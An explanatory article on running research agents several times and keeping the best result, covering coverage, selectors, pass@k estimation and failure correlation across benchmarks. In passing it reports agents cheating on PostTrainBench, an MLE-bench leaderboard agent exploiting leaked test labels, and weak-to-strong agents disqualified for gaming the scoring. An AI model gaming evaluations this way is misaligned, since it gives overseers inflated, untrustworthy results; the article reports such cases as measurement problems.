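# Running a research agent several times and keeping the best result

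## What it means to run an agent several times and keep the best result

Best-of-n means making n attempts at the same task and keeping one. It is common in work with research agents. A research agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that plans, writes and runs code, reads the results and continues until it submits a piece of research work. Each attempt is a complete run, from a fresh start to a submission. With the same instructions and the same number of hours, an agent can produce nothing usable on one attempt and beat a published method on another, so people run it several times.

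The difficulty sits in the word "best". Somebody has to decide which attempt that is, usually without access to the score that matters.

### One attempt, and why the next one ends differently

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a small language model that has so far learned only to continue text, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), one high-end graphics processor and ten hours. The agent has to train the model further to raise its score on the benchmark.

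In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 trained a model for HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. Before training, the model scored 0% on a sample of 20 problems. The agent searched the web for training data, wrote a training script that filtered out benchmark problems, and started training on about 203,000 examples. Almost six hours later, the job timed out at 38% complete. With under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished a training run. After a delay caused by a missing configuration file, the model scored 28.7%. A last run on 30,000 examples, started near the end, raised the score to 37.3%. The attempt took 9 hours 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees, plus up to $30 for the processor.

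More than half of that attempt's time went into a job that was too big. An attempt that started with 20,000 examples would have had those hours for something else. Chance decides such things because a language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, usually with some deliberate randomness, and each token influences all later ones. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at repairing real software and found that two attempts at the same task typically diverge within the first 1% of their length. Turning off the deliberate randomness only delays the divergence, because rounding errors and the way servers batch requests still change the output.

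In one of their examples, a small difference led to opposite results. Two attempts at a repair in Django, a web framework, matched for 93 tokens. Then one continued with a plan to search for a particular class, and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first went straight to one file and put its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and fixed the problem.

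Differences between runs can become very large over a ten-hour task. Rank and colleagues ran their stronger agents three times on everything. Opus 4.5 averaged 29.3% on HumanEval, with a standard deviation of 8.4 points, and 61.7% on a test of calling software functions correctly, with a standard deviation of 26 points. Runs that cheated received the untrained model's score, which may widen some of these spreads. Newer agents do better on average. The top overall score in March 2026 was 23.2%, and *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 32.9% for Claude Opus 4.8.

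*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) compared the best and worst run of each task and found that, on 9 of 10 tasks, the best run tested more new ideas in its second half. When one model ran the same task twice, the higher-scoring run had tested more new ideas in its second half in 11 of 16 pairs. This tendency is not strong enough to predict which attempt will succeed, so people make several.

### The terms, and the identity that connects them

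Suppose a user of the HumanEval task would accept a score of 35%, and three of eight attempts truly reach it. The *per-attempt success rate*, p, is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and the best estimate here is three in eight. *Coverage*, which many papers write as pass@n or pass@k, is the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds, whether or not anyone can tell which. This batch counts towards coverage because it contains a success, even if the user then discards the three good models.

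The per-attempt success rate and coverage can differ widely. For one agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, the per-attempt success rate averaged 34.4% over 500 repair tasks, while coverage with five attempts was 52.9%. All five attempts succeeded on only 15.5% of tasks. On about 37% of tasks, some attempts succeeded and others failed, and the choice of which attempt to keep matters on those tasks.

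A *selector* is the rule, test or judge that makes this choice, for instance "keep the model that solves most of these 100 problems I wrote myself". *Selected success* is the chance that the attempt it keeps is a success. With a good selector, the user above usually gets one of the three good models. A selector that picks at random gives a chance of three in eight, the same as a single attempt.

*Oracle selection* means choosing the best run by its true final score, which a real user does not have. Researchers do this routinely because they have that score. *FML-bench* (2025), a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, gave each agent three rounds and kept the one with the best test-set score. The result is an upper bound on what any selection method could have obtained from those three rounds.

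A *held-out check* is a test on data or conditions that the agent could not see or tune to during its attempt. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes a research agent that also searches astronomical data, gives a good example. The agent claims that certain stars dim periodically, and the check is whether the predicted dips appear in later telescope observations that no agent could read. The 37.3% in the HumanEval attempt is weaker evidence, because the agent had run the benchmark's evaluation script during the attempt and could adjust its training to the results.

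One identity ties these terms together, and the rest of the subject hangs on it. A selector can only keep a good attempt if there is one to keep. So:

**selected success = chance that a good attempt exists × chance that the selector picks a good one, given that one exists**

The chance that a good attempt exists is just coverage. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, measured everything needed to fill in the rest. They had GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, make eight attempts at each of the same 500 repair tasks, and let language-model judges choose without sight of the hidden tests. A single attempt succeeded on 67.0% of tasks. The eight attempts contained a correct repair on 79.0%, and the judges' choice was correct on 76.4%. The chance of picking a good attempt when there was one is therefore 76.4/79.0, or about 97%:

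0.790 × 0.967 = 0.764

This helps show what to fix. Of the tasks this system still failed, 89% had no correct repair among the eight attempts, so even a perfect judge would not have helped on those tasks. The judge was the bottleneck in another of their experiments, which used attempts from a different model. Coverage was 79.2%, but selected success was only 67.0%. When the researchers gave the judge access to the code repository and kept the same attempts, selected success rose to 69.6%.

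More attempts do not always help. Coverage can only go up with n, but the other factor in the identity, the chance of picking a good attempt, usually changes too. With a random pick, that chance falls in inverse proportion to coverage, so selected success stays at p for any n. Best-of-n improves on a single attempt only when the selector does better than a random pick.

### How research differs from an exam question

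Much of the theory of repeated attempts developed around questions with a right answer, such as a sum, a proof, or a program that passes its tests. Open-ended research differs from these questions in ways that affect every term above.

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) uses continuous scores. Its 26 engineering and scientific tasks, such as designing an aircraft or forecasting a storm surge, have no pass mark. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest agent tested, averaged 54.6% of the way from the starting solution to an estimated ceiling. Oracle selection from eight attempts raised the average to 68.3%. With continuous scores, one can either measure how many points the selector adds or count every score above a chosen threshold as a success. The identity applies again if one uses a threshold.

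Whether the best of several attempts counts as a success depends on the score it has to beat. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five published machine-learning papers, removed each paper's new method from its code, and asked an agent running GPT-5 to find a method that beats the older ones left in place. On the continual-learning task (teaching a model new categories without it losing the old ones), three attempts averaged 30.8% accuracy and the best reached 80.4%. The older method that came with the task already scored 86.8%, so even the best attempt was worse than what the user started with. On a task about explaining predictions from time series, the best attempt scored 0.589 on the main measure, against 0.448 for the older method and 0.463 for the published one. It was the only one of 15 attempts across the five tasks to beat the older method.

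*Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) points out that agents produce no result on a meaningful fraction of runs, and that the common practice of averaging only successful runs hides this. On the materials-science task in ResearchGym, one of three attempts scored 41.9 and the other two counted as zeros, so the average is 14.0 across all attempts but 41.9 across successful ones. Anyone estimating p has to count attempts that produce no result as failures.

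A user who wants a faster database or a better forecasting model also has no answer key to show whether attempt five is the right one, so they have to build a check. Cole and colleagues could compare such a check with the truth on 21 of their tasks. Choosing among eight attempts by their scores on the cases the agents could see added 6.4 points over a random pick, about half of what oracle selection would have added.

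Research attempts are also expensive. A language model answers an exam question in seconds or minutes, and a hundred more answers cost little. The OWE-Bench tasks allow 4 to 18 hours each, and an attempt by Fable 5.2 cost $105 on average in model fees, excluding hardware, so eight attempts at one task cost about $840. So people running research agents use an n of three or eight, rather than the hundreds that exam-style experiments may use, and have to estimate p from very few attempts.

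The check itself has measurement error. The agent in the HumanEval attempt measured 37.3% on 150 problems. If those problems are a random sample of the kind the user cares about, the standard error is about 4 points, so another attempt that scores 34% may well be just as good. Keeping the attempt with the highest score therefore selects partly for lucky measurements, not only for better work. To guard against this, the system in *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) repeats an experiment with a different random seed before accepting an improvement small enough to be noise.

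### Independent attempts, search inside an attempt, and agents that share

"We ran the agent many times" can describe three quite different arrangements, and the arithmetic of best-of-n applies cleanly to only one.

*Independent attempts* start fresh and share nothing. In *ScienceFlow* (2026), for example, every run takes place in an isolated environment, no state passes between runs, and the agent never sees test labels or feedback from them. If attempt four can read a file that attempt two left behind, they aren't independent. Even isolated attempts can have related outcomes, because attempts by the same model at the same task can all fail for the same reason.

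*Search inside an attempt* is what the agent does between its start and its submission. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) separates linear search, in which the agent follows one line of work and builds on its latest results, from tree and evolutionary search, in which it keeps many earlier versions and chooses which to develop next. An agent may try two hundred programs this way, but if it submits one result at the end, it has made one attempt. The programs don't count as separate draws in the coverage calculation, because each grew out of earlier ones. A more elaborate search doesn't guarantee a better attempt. In *FML-bench* (2026), a later study with the same name as the benchmark above, the simplest strategy, which keeps a change only if it improves the score, had an average improvement of 0.192 over 18 tasks, compared with 0.193 for a four-stage tree search.

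Some systems that start a new model for each proposal are running a single search, not repeated attempts. Infinity Machine gives each new model an earlier solution to improve and a summary of the scores so far, so the whole session counts as one attempt.

*Teams of agents that share findings* work at the same time and read each other's results. In AutoScientists, nine agents share a record of the best program so far, every experiment and its outcome, and the approaches that failed. Gao and colleagues also ran a version without the record, in which each agent worked alone. The score dropped from 0.924 to 0.435 on a task about communication between cells, but only from 0.867 to 0.853 on one about predicting a drug side effect. Sharing keeps agents from repeating each other's failed approaches, but one agent's mistaken conclusion can also mislead the other eight. A team of nine therefore counts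 as one attempt, and a user who wants best-of-three has to run the whole team three times.

A user running independent attempts has to estimate how much another attempt is likely to add, and decide how to choose among the attempts already made and when to stop. Because each attempt costs $105, the user first needs a usable estimate of p.

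## Estimating how much extra attempts will add

A user can estimate the gain from extra attempts by running a *pilot*, a small batch of independent attempts at the task. The user can keep any good result from the pilot. The estimate helps to set a budget for later runs of the same kind and to judge whether somebody else's best-of-eight result needed luck.

### Coverage for a known success rate

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When attempts are independent, the chance that two of them both fail is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)^n. Coverage is the chance that they do not all fail:

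**coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^n**

| Attempts (n) | p = 0.05 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 10% | 36% | 75% |
| 4 | 19% | 59% | 94% |
| 8 | 34% | 83% | 99.6% |
| 16 | 56% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 32 | 81% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Each attempt adds less than the one before, because an attempt only helps if all the earlier ones failed. Attempt number n adds p(1 − p)^(n−1). At p = 0.2, the first attempt adds 20 percentage points and the eighth about 4. At p = 0.05, the decline is slower, from 5 points to 3.5, but the total also climbs slowly. Reaching 90% coverage takes 4 attempts at p = 0.5, 11 at p = 0.2 and 45 at p = 0.05. At $105 per attempt, these cost $420, $1,155 and $4,725.

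The formula holds only if the attempts are independent and p is for a single task. An average over many tasks won't work, because tasks differ in difficulty.

### Estimating coverage from a pilot

In practice nobody knows p. Suppose a pilot of ten attempts contains three successes, and the user wants to know the coverage of four attempts. Putting p = 0.3 into the formula gives 1 − 0.7^4, or 76%, but a better method gives 83%.

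It works by counting groups. Ten attempts contain 210 different groups of four. Seven of the attempts failed, and 35 of the groups consist entirely of those failures. The other 175 groups contain at least one success, and 175/210 is 83%. In general, for m pilot attempts with c successes:

**estimated coverage = 1 − C(m − c, n) / C(m, n)**

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The estimator is *unbiased*, meaning that over many pilots its average equals the true coverage. This holds because any four attempts from the pilot are a fair sample of four independent attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the HumanEval benchmark, gives the formula and shows that the obvious method consistently underestimates coverage.

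The difference appears when we draw four attempts from the pilot one at a time. The obvious method puts each attempt back before drawing the next, so it can count the same failed attempt several times. This makes the chance of four failures 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24%. Without putting attempts back, the chance is 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7, or 17%.

The obvious estimate is biased low because the coverage curve flattens as p rises. Suppose the true p is 0.3, so four attempts have 76% coverage. A pilot with four successes in ten gives an estimate of 87%, which is 11 points too high, while a pilot with two successes gives 59%, which is 17 points too low. These errors don't cancel, so the estimate averages only 70% over all possible pilots of ten.

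The pilot with three successes gives an estimate of 83%, which is still too high if p is 0.3. Pilots with two successes give 67%, those with four give 93%, and the average over all possible pilots is 76%.

The estimator only works for n up to m, and it becomes crude well before n reaches m. With three successes in ten attempts, it estimates 100% for eight attempts, because only seven failed and so any group of eight includes a success. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) plotted coverage on *MLE-bench*, a benchmark of 75 data-science competitions, only up to half the number of runs they had. That is a sensible rule for a pilot too, which would then need at least eight attempts to estimate the coverage of four.

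To predict the results of more attempts than the pilot included, a user with one task can only try a range of plausible values for p in the formula. Pilots on many tasks allow a better method, which Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. They fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the success rates of all the tasks together, and compute the expected coverage from it. They tested this on mathematics problems, programming problems and attempts to get harmful answers out of a model, and checked the predictions against 10,000 recorded attempts per problem. Their predictions were more accurate than those of the common method, which extends a straight line on logarithmic axes and often predicted success rates above 100%.

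### The expected best score

Turning a continuous score into a pass or a fail loses information. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored published runs from eight agent benchmarks, including ALE-Bench. Contest scores on ALE-Bench separated the ten best agents, but the same agents tied when they were scored only on whether they beat the median human.

The counting method also works for such scores. It takes the highest score in every possible group of n pilot attempts and averages those highest scores. Suppose four attempts scored 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.2. Of the six possible pairs, one has a best score of 0, two have 0.2 and three have 0.6, so the expected best of two is 2.2/6, or about 0.37. The expected best of three is 0.5. If all the scores are 0 or 1, the method gives the same result as the coverage estimator.

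For larger pilots, you can calculate the average without listing the groups. If you sort the scores from lowest to highest, the score in position i is the best in C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(m, n) groups, and that fraction is its weight in the average.

Extra attempts can add very different amounts even when the mean score is the same. If four attempts all score 0.2, the best of any number of them is still 0.2. If they score 0, 0, 0 and 0.8, the mean is also 0.2, but the expected best of two picked at random is 0.4. The higher of two scores equals their average plus half the gap between them, so a second attempt adds half the average gap between attempts, whatever the mean. By the same rule, a second attempt at a pass-or-fail task adds p(1 − p) to the chance of success, where p is the chance that a single attempt passes. This gain is largest at p = 0.5, where outcomes vary most.

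With several attempts, an agent with a lower average score can produce a better best result than one with a higher average, if its scores vary more. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected best of three is about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected best of eight is about 1.42 above. Suppose one agent averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and another averages 45 with a standard deviation of 20. The first is the better choice for a single attempt, but with eight attempts each, the expected best score is about 57 for the first and 73 for the second. This assumes that the spread reflects real differences in quality, not measurement noise.

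### What repeated attempts have added on research tasks

Several groups have measured how much separate attempts at research and engineering tasks differ. They used the benchmark's own grading to identify the good results, so their figures are for oracle selection, and a user with an imperfect selector would gain less from extra attempts.

The gains on ResearchGym are very large. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave their GPT-5 agent 12 hours and $10 of model fees per attempt, with three attempts at each task:

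| Task and measure | Average of three ± standard deviation | Best of three | Older method supplied with the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning, accuracy (%) | 30.75 ± 37.39 | 80.42 | 86.75 |
| Materials-science text, F1 score (%) | 13.95 ± 24.16 | 41.85 | 84.40 |
| Finding the text that matches an image, correct first result (%) | 37.42 ± 24.00 | 58.95 | 60.65 |
| Explaining time-series predictions, main measure | 0.329 ± 0.276 | 0.589 | 0.448 |
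| Reinforcement learning, average return | 580 ± 585 | 1,407 | 3,395 |

On three of the five tasks, the standard deviation is larger than the average. Across all five, the agent averaged 0.39 of the published method's score, and its best attempts averaged 0.76. Keeping the best of three attempts therefore nearly doubled the agent's score, though it still beat the published method on only one task.

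Each task was attempted only three times, so each "best of three" in the table is a single observation. On the materials task, two attempts scored zero and the third scored 41.85, so the expected best of two is 27.9 and the estimated best of three is 41.85. If the true rate of usable results on that task is one in three, a new batch of three attempts would still contain none about 30% of the time.

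The gain from extra attempts can be small. In *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, three times on each of 51 MLE-bench competitions. On a scale where 0 is the worst human entry and 100 is the best, the average was 50.6 and the best of three was 52.8.

Part of the contrast with ResearchGym comes from how failed attempts are counted. Zhang and colleagues excluded attempts without a valid submission from the average, unless all three failed. Suppose two attempts score 60 and 62 and the third fails. The average is 61 if the failure is left out and 41 if it counts as zero. The best score is 62 either way, so best-of-three adds either 1 point or 21. The 21-point gain is the relevant one for a user who also has to pay for the failed attempt.

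*Verifiable pXRD* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports pass-or-fail results from a laboratory science. Powder X-ray diffraction (pXRD) measures how a powdered crystal scatters X-rays, and the agent has to work out the arrangement of atoms that produced the pattern. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made eight attempts at each of the 20 simulated problems in pXRD-Bench-20, each in a fresh workspace with a one-hour limit. Coverage rose from 68.8% with one attempt to 90%, or 18 of the 20 problems, with eight. The agent solved some problems every time and others never, so the gain came from the problems it solved only some of the time.

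All 160 attempts together cost about $446 in model fees, or $2.80 each. Chen and colleagues also compared two models in a simpler version of the agent. Five attempts with GPT-5.6 Luna had higher expected coverage than one with Sol and cost an estimated 30% less, but a user would still have to identify the right answer among Luna's five. The coverage figures are somewhat generous, because the agent could submit alternative structures alongside its main answer and a match with any of them counted. The researchers had also looked at these 20 problems while developing their methods, so coverage might be lower on new problems.

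Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development*, gave agents a requirements document for each of 50 software projects and had them write the whole program. They ran each agent three times with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best agent met 796 requirements in all three runs and another 526 in only one.

Zeng and colleagues take this as a sign that best-of-n could work, if the cost of about $7 per run is acceptable. But the 526 requirements are spread over three programs, so a user who keeps only one gets about 175 of them on average. To get all 526, somebody would have to merge the programs. Some of the differences may also be grading errors. A language model decided which requirements each program met, and on a sample it agreed with human experts 76% to 84% of the time.

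MLE-bench has the longest history of such measurements. Chan and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if it would have won at least a bronze medal against the human competitors. In 2024, an agent running OpenAI's o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt and 34.1% with eight. With the weaker GPT-4o, it won a medal in 8.7% with one attempt and 17.0% with six, so six attempts were about as good as one with o1-preview. The researchers had 16 runs per competition for o1-preview and 36 for GPT-4o, and they applied the unbiased estimator to each competition before averaging. Applying the coverage formula to the 16.9% average instead would have predicted 77% for eight attempts. This is more than twice the measured figure because the competitions differ so much in difficulty.

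Agents now do far better with one attempt than those agents did with eight. *Pro$^2$ Agent* (2026) reports medals in 76.0% of the competitions with a single 48-hour run on each, so further attempts can add at most 24 percentage points. *ScienceFlow* reports medals in 54 of the 75 competitions, or 72.0%, in at least one of three runs. That figure is coverage with three attempts, so it shouldn't be ranked against single-run figures.

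Some of the recent progress may not be real, because several competitions come with files that give away the answers, and repeated attempts give an agent more chances to find them. The top entry on the leaderboard in OpenAI's *mle bench* repository, from February 2026, scores 77.8%, but its developers acknowledge that their agent exploits leaked test labels. The best entry without such an acknowledgement scores 61.3%.

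### How far to trust a small pilot

OpenAI recommends at least three runs per competition for reporting an MLE-bench score. That works reasonably well for an average over 75 competitions, because errors on individual competitions partly cancel. A user with one task can estimate very little from three attempts.

The standard way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range that contains the true value in at least 95% of pilots. With one success in three, the exact interval for p runs from about 1% to 91%. The coverage of three attempts could then be anything from 3% to over 99%, so the pilot shows little more than that success is possible.

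Ten attempts narrow the range but still leave it wide. With three successes in ten, the interval for p runs from 7% to 65%. The coverage of four attempts is estimated at 83%, but its interval runs from 24% to 99%.

If no attempt in the pilot succeeds, the estimator returns zero for every n, as if the agent could never do the task. Ten failures make a high success rate unlikely, but further attempts may still succeed. An agent with a 26% success rate would fail all ten attempts in about one in twenty pilots, and eight more attempts by that agent would have a 91% chance of including at least one success.

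Estimates for large n are usually the least certain. Kazdan and colleagues give formulas for the standard error at the two extremes, where n is one or the total number of attempts in the pilot. In a pilot of ten attempts with a true p of 0.2, the standard error is 13 percentage points for the estimate of p and 31 points for the estimated coverage of ten attempts. The coverage estimate can only be 0% or 100%, because the pilot contains just one group of ten.

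Continuous scores have a similar weakness. The forecast depends heavily on the pilot's highest scores, so one lucky or unlucky attempt can change it by more than a factor of two. In the example with scores of 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.6, dropping the 0.6 cuts the expected best score of two attempts from 0.37 to 0.13.

Running the calculation at both ends of the interval shows whether the uncertainty in p affects the decision. At $105 per attempt, a batch of four costs $420. After three successes in ten pilot attempts, the average cost per batch that contains a success is about $430 if p is at the top of its range and $1,700 if it is at the bottom. If a success is worth $5,000 to the user, who can reliably recognise it, the batch is worth running in either case. If a success is worth $1,000, the decision depends on where p lies in its range, and the pilot is too small to determine that.

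## Finding out whether attempts fail for the same reasons

Extra attempts stop helping when they keep failing for the same reason. The task may be too hard for the agent, so that p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is zero or close to it. Or the agent may be capable of the task but choose the same unsuccessful approach nearly every time. Switching to another model may not help, because different models often fail on the same tasks. A fresh attempt can often succeed when a capable agent failed because it went off course during a run.

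### How differences in difficulty limit coverage

Suppose an agent succeeds on 30% of its attempts, averaged over a set of tasks. If its chance of success is 30% on every task, eight attempts reach 94% coverage. If its chance is 60% on half of the tasks and zero on the rest, the average is still 30%, but eight attempts reach just under 50% coverage because the agent solves almost every task in the first half and none in the second. More attempts can't raise coverage above 50%.

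| Attempts | p = 0.3 on every task | p = 0.6 on half, 0 on half | p follows a beta distribution with mean 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% | 41% |
| 4 | 76% | 49% | 50% |
| 8 | 94% | just under 50% | 59% |
| 16 | 99.7% | just under 50% | 67% |

Putting an average p into the coverage formula always overestimates coverage when tasks differ in difficulty and n is at least two. This follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average height of an upward-bending curve at several points is at least its height at the average point. The chance that all n attempts fail, (1 − p)^n, is such a curve. With eight attempts, that chance is 100% at p = 0 and 0.07% at p = 0.6, which average to about 50%. At the average p of 0.3, it is only 5.8%. Easy tasks can't make up for impossible ones, because an easy task's chance of being solved is already close to 100% and can hardly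 rise further.

The last column of the table uses a beta distribution, the same kind that Kazdan and colleagues fitted to success rates. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the curve it produces. The distribution has two parameters, α and β, and its mean is α/(α + β). When the number of attempts n is large, the share of tasks still unsolved follows a power law, shrinking roughly in proportion to n^(−α). The smaller α is, the more tasks have a very low p, and the slower coverage rises.

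When p is 0.3 on every task, about two more attempts halve the share of unsolved tasks. Under the power law, halving that share takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, which is about ten times as many at the table's α of 0.3. Eight attempts leave 41% of tasks unsolved, and about 80 leave 21%.

Each failure also lowers the chance that the next attempt at the same task will succeed. In the example where half the tasks are impossible, the first attempt at a randomly chosen task has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance. The chance is 8% after two failures and under 4% after three, because each failure makes it more likely that the task is one of the impossible ones. With the beta distribution from the table, the chance is 15% after one failure and then falls more slowly, to 10% after two, 7.5% after three and about 3% after eight.

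### The effective number of samples

Bay and Yearick measure this effect with a tool from survey research. A pollster who interviews eight people in one household learns less about the country than one who interviews eight strangers, because household members tend to think alike. Similarly, we learn less about an agent's average performance from eight attempts at one task than from one attempt at each of eight different tasks.

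The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, expresses how strongly the outcomes of two attempts at the same task go together. If s is the average success rate over all tasks, then:

**ρ = (variance of p across tasks) / [s(1 − s)]**

It is 0 if all tasks have the same p, and 1 if the agent always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest. The effective number of samples is then:

**effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]**

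In the example with p = 0.6 on half of the tasks and 0 on the others, every task's p is 0.3 from the average, so the variance is 0.09. Dividing by 0.3 × 0.7 gives a ρ of 0.43. Eight attempts per task have an effective number of 8/(1 + 7 × 0.43), or 2. The effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 2.3 here, however large n becomes.

This matters when estimating an agent's average success rate on a kind of task. Eight attempts at each of 50 tasks give 400 results, but the estimate is only as precise as one from 100 independent results. Its standard error is 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for 400 independent results. Adding tasks improves the precision more than adding attempts at the same tasks.

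Bay and Yearick stress that the formula governs how precisely one can estimate a benchmark average and does not cap coverage, so it does not mean that eight attempts at a single task are worth only two. On a single task with p above zero, coverage is still 1 − (1 − p)^n, which approaches 100% as n grows. They also checked whether attempts at the same problem were correlated for any reason other than its difficulty. They used answers from a very small 2024 Llama model, which had attempted 500 maths problems 256 times per problem in each of five sessions. The remaining correlation was about 0.0007, or practically zero.

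So for a fixed task, model and set of instructions, the coverage formula holds, and a shared reason for failure appears as a low p. But besides the task, p depends on the model, the prompt, the tools and the time limit, all of which the user can change.

You can calculate ρ from a pilot that covers many tasks. Among all pairs of attempts at the same task, q is the share in which both succeeded. If each task had the same number of attempts, ρ is approximately (q − s²)/[s(1 − s)].

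### Tasks that stay unsolved

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed recorded answers to 128 competition maths problems, with 10,000 answers per problem. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solved them 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, the model would solve 96% of them at least once in ten tries. The real figure was 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the problems.

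Bay and Yearick used recordings from the same collection to estimate ρ for two Llama-3 models on two sets of maths problems, and found values between 0.41 and 0.61. With 10,000 attempts, coverage was still at least 98% in every case, so very few of the problems were truly impossible for these models. But a task that is possible can still be too expensive for someone who pays for research attempts. At p = 0.001, the first success takes 1,000 attempts on average, which would cost $105,000 at the $105 per attempt of the OWE-Bench tasks.

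These results come from old models and short questions. There is less evidence about agents on long tasks, but it shows a similar spread. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) analysed records of 22 models on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks that involve tools such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops, with three runs per task. Across the 2,286 combinations of model and task, all three runs failed in 65.0%, all three succeeded in 12.5%, and the results were mixed in 22.5%.

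The average success rate in these records is about 24%. If every combination had this success rate, 54% of them would have mixed results and about 1% would succeed all three times. Lee's counts give a ρ of about 0.58, although part of this comes from differences between the models. The 65% figure overstates how many tasks the agents could not do, because an agent with a 20% success rate fails three times in a row about half the time. The data also predate current agents. The best model in them, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, succeeded on only 38.6% of attempts.

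Iyengar also looked at 175 agent systems that developers had submitted to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. All 175 failed on 26 of the issues, and 67 issues were each solved by fewer than 5% of the systems. When every attempt at a task fails, the task may be too hard, or its tests may reject correct solutions. You can't tell which from the number of failures, so it's worth checking the tests before running more attempts.

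Forecasts also depend on whether they allow for unsolvable tasks. A beta distribution assumes that no task has p = 0, so its predicted coverage always rises towards 100%. When Iyengar used small pilots to predict the coverage of the 175 systems together, the beta distribution was off by 3.8 points on average. A method that allows some tasks to have p = 0 was off by 2.2.

### Attempts that repeat the same approach

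An agent that can solve a task may still fail on every attempt because it starts the same way each time. Murali, Coelho and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Parallel Sampling*, found this in agents that answer questions by searching for documents. For one question, the agent had to find the NASA award number behind a particular researcher's work. In all four attempts, it opened with nearly the same query, found the same wrong award number in a different paper, and used up its budget without finding the right record.

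In a set of such questions, those on which all four attempts failed tended to have very similar first queries and overlapping search results. This doesn't prove that similarity caused the failures, since a hard question could lead to both. To measure the effect of changing the first query, the researchers had the model write 16 possible first queries in one go, picked the four that differed most, and started one attempt from each. The rest of the search worked as before.

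This raised coverage with four attempts by 5 to 7 percentage points for four of the five models Murali and colleagues tested, on questions that require combining facts from several documents. The smallest model gained about 3 points. Increasing the randomness of the model's output also helped, but less. All five were small open models with at most 12 billion parameters, and the researchers did not test whether the same problem affects agents that write code.

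It appears to affect research agents. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents worked on training a language model and had 447 datasets to choose from. Within an hour, all four had picked the same public collection of worked reasoning as their main source. It made up 76–87% of the public data in each agent's first mixture. None ran a controlled comparison with another source, and together they looked at only 43 of the datasets. The agents could read each other's files, so some of this may be copying. They also tried and failed to diversify. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes a similar narrowing within a single run, where an agent increasingly makes only the kinds of edits that reliably raise its score.

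Such habits can reduce coverage. Suppose a task has two approaches, one that works 60% of the time and one that never works. An agent that picks the failing approach nine times out of ten has a p of 0.06, so eight attempts give 39% coverage. If the user assigns four attempts to each approach instead, coverage is 97%.

The same assignment lowers coverage if the agent already tends to pick the approach that works. An agent that picks it nine times out of ten has a p of 0.54. With eight attempts, dividing them evenly between the approaches lowers coverage only from 99.8% to 97%. With two attempts, coverage falls from 79% to 60%, because one of the two is certain to fail. Assigning different approaches is therefore most useful when there are many attempts, or when the agent's usual approach has already failed several times.

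### The weak-to-strong experiment

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic compared agents that were assigned research directions with agents that were not. The agents worked on *weak-to-strong supervision*, the problem of training a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. This stands in for a future problem in AI safety, in which people have to supervise systems smarter than themselves. The weak teacher and the strong student were both small open models, with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. In the main experiment, the student had to learn to predict which of two chat replies people prefer.

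The score was the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR. It is 0 if the student does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would after training on correct answers. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and training on correct answers would raise the student to 80%, a method that raises the student to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Then nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel. Each proposed ideas, wrote code and ran experiments in its own isolated workspace. The agents posted findings to a shared forum, could download each other's code, and could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. After five days and a combined 800 agent-hours, they reached a PGR of 0.97. This cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees, or $22 per agent-hour.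 The PGR of 0.97 may be somewhat too high, because it is the best of many scored submissions, and the researchers had to disqualify some entries for gaming the scoring.

Each of the nine agents had started from a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight than others. The researchers also ran a team of nine agents without assigned directions. That team improved more slowly and finished with a lower score, although Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes that score as almost triple the human baseline.

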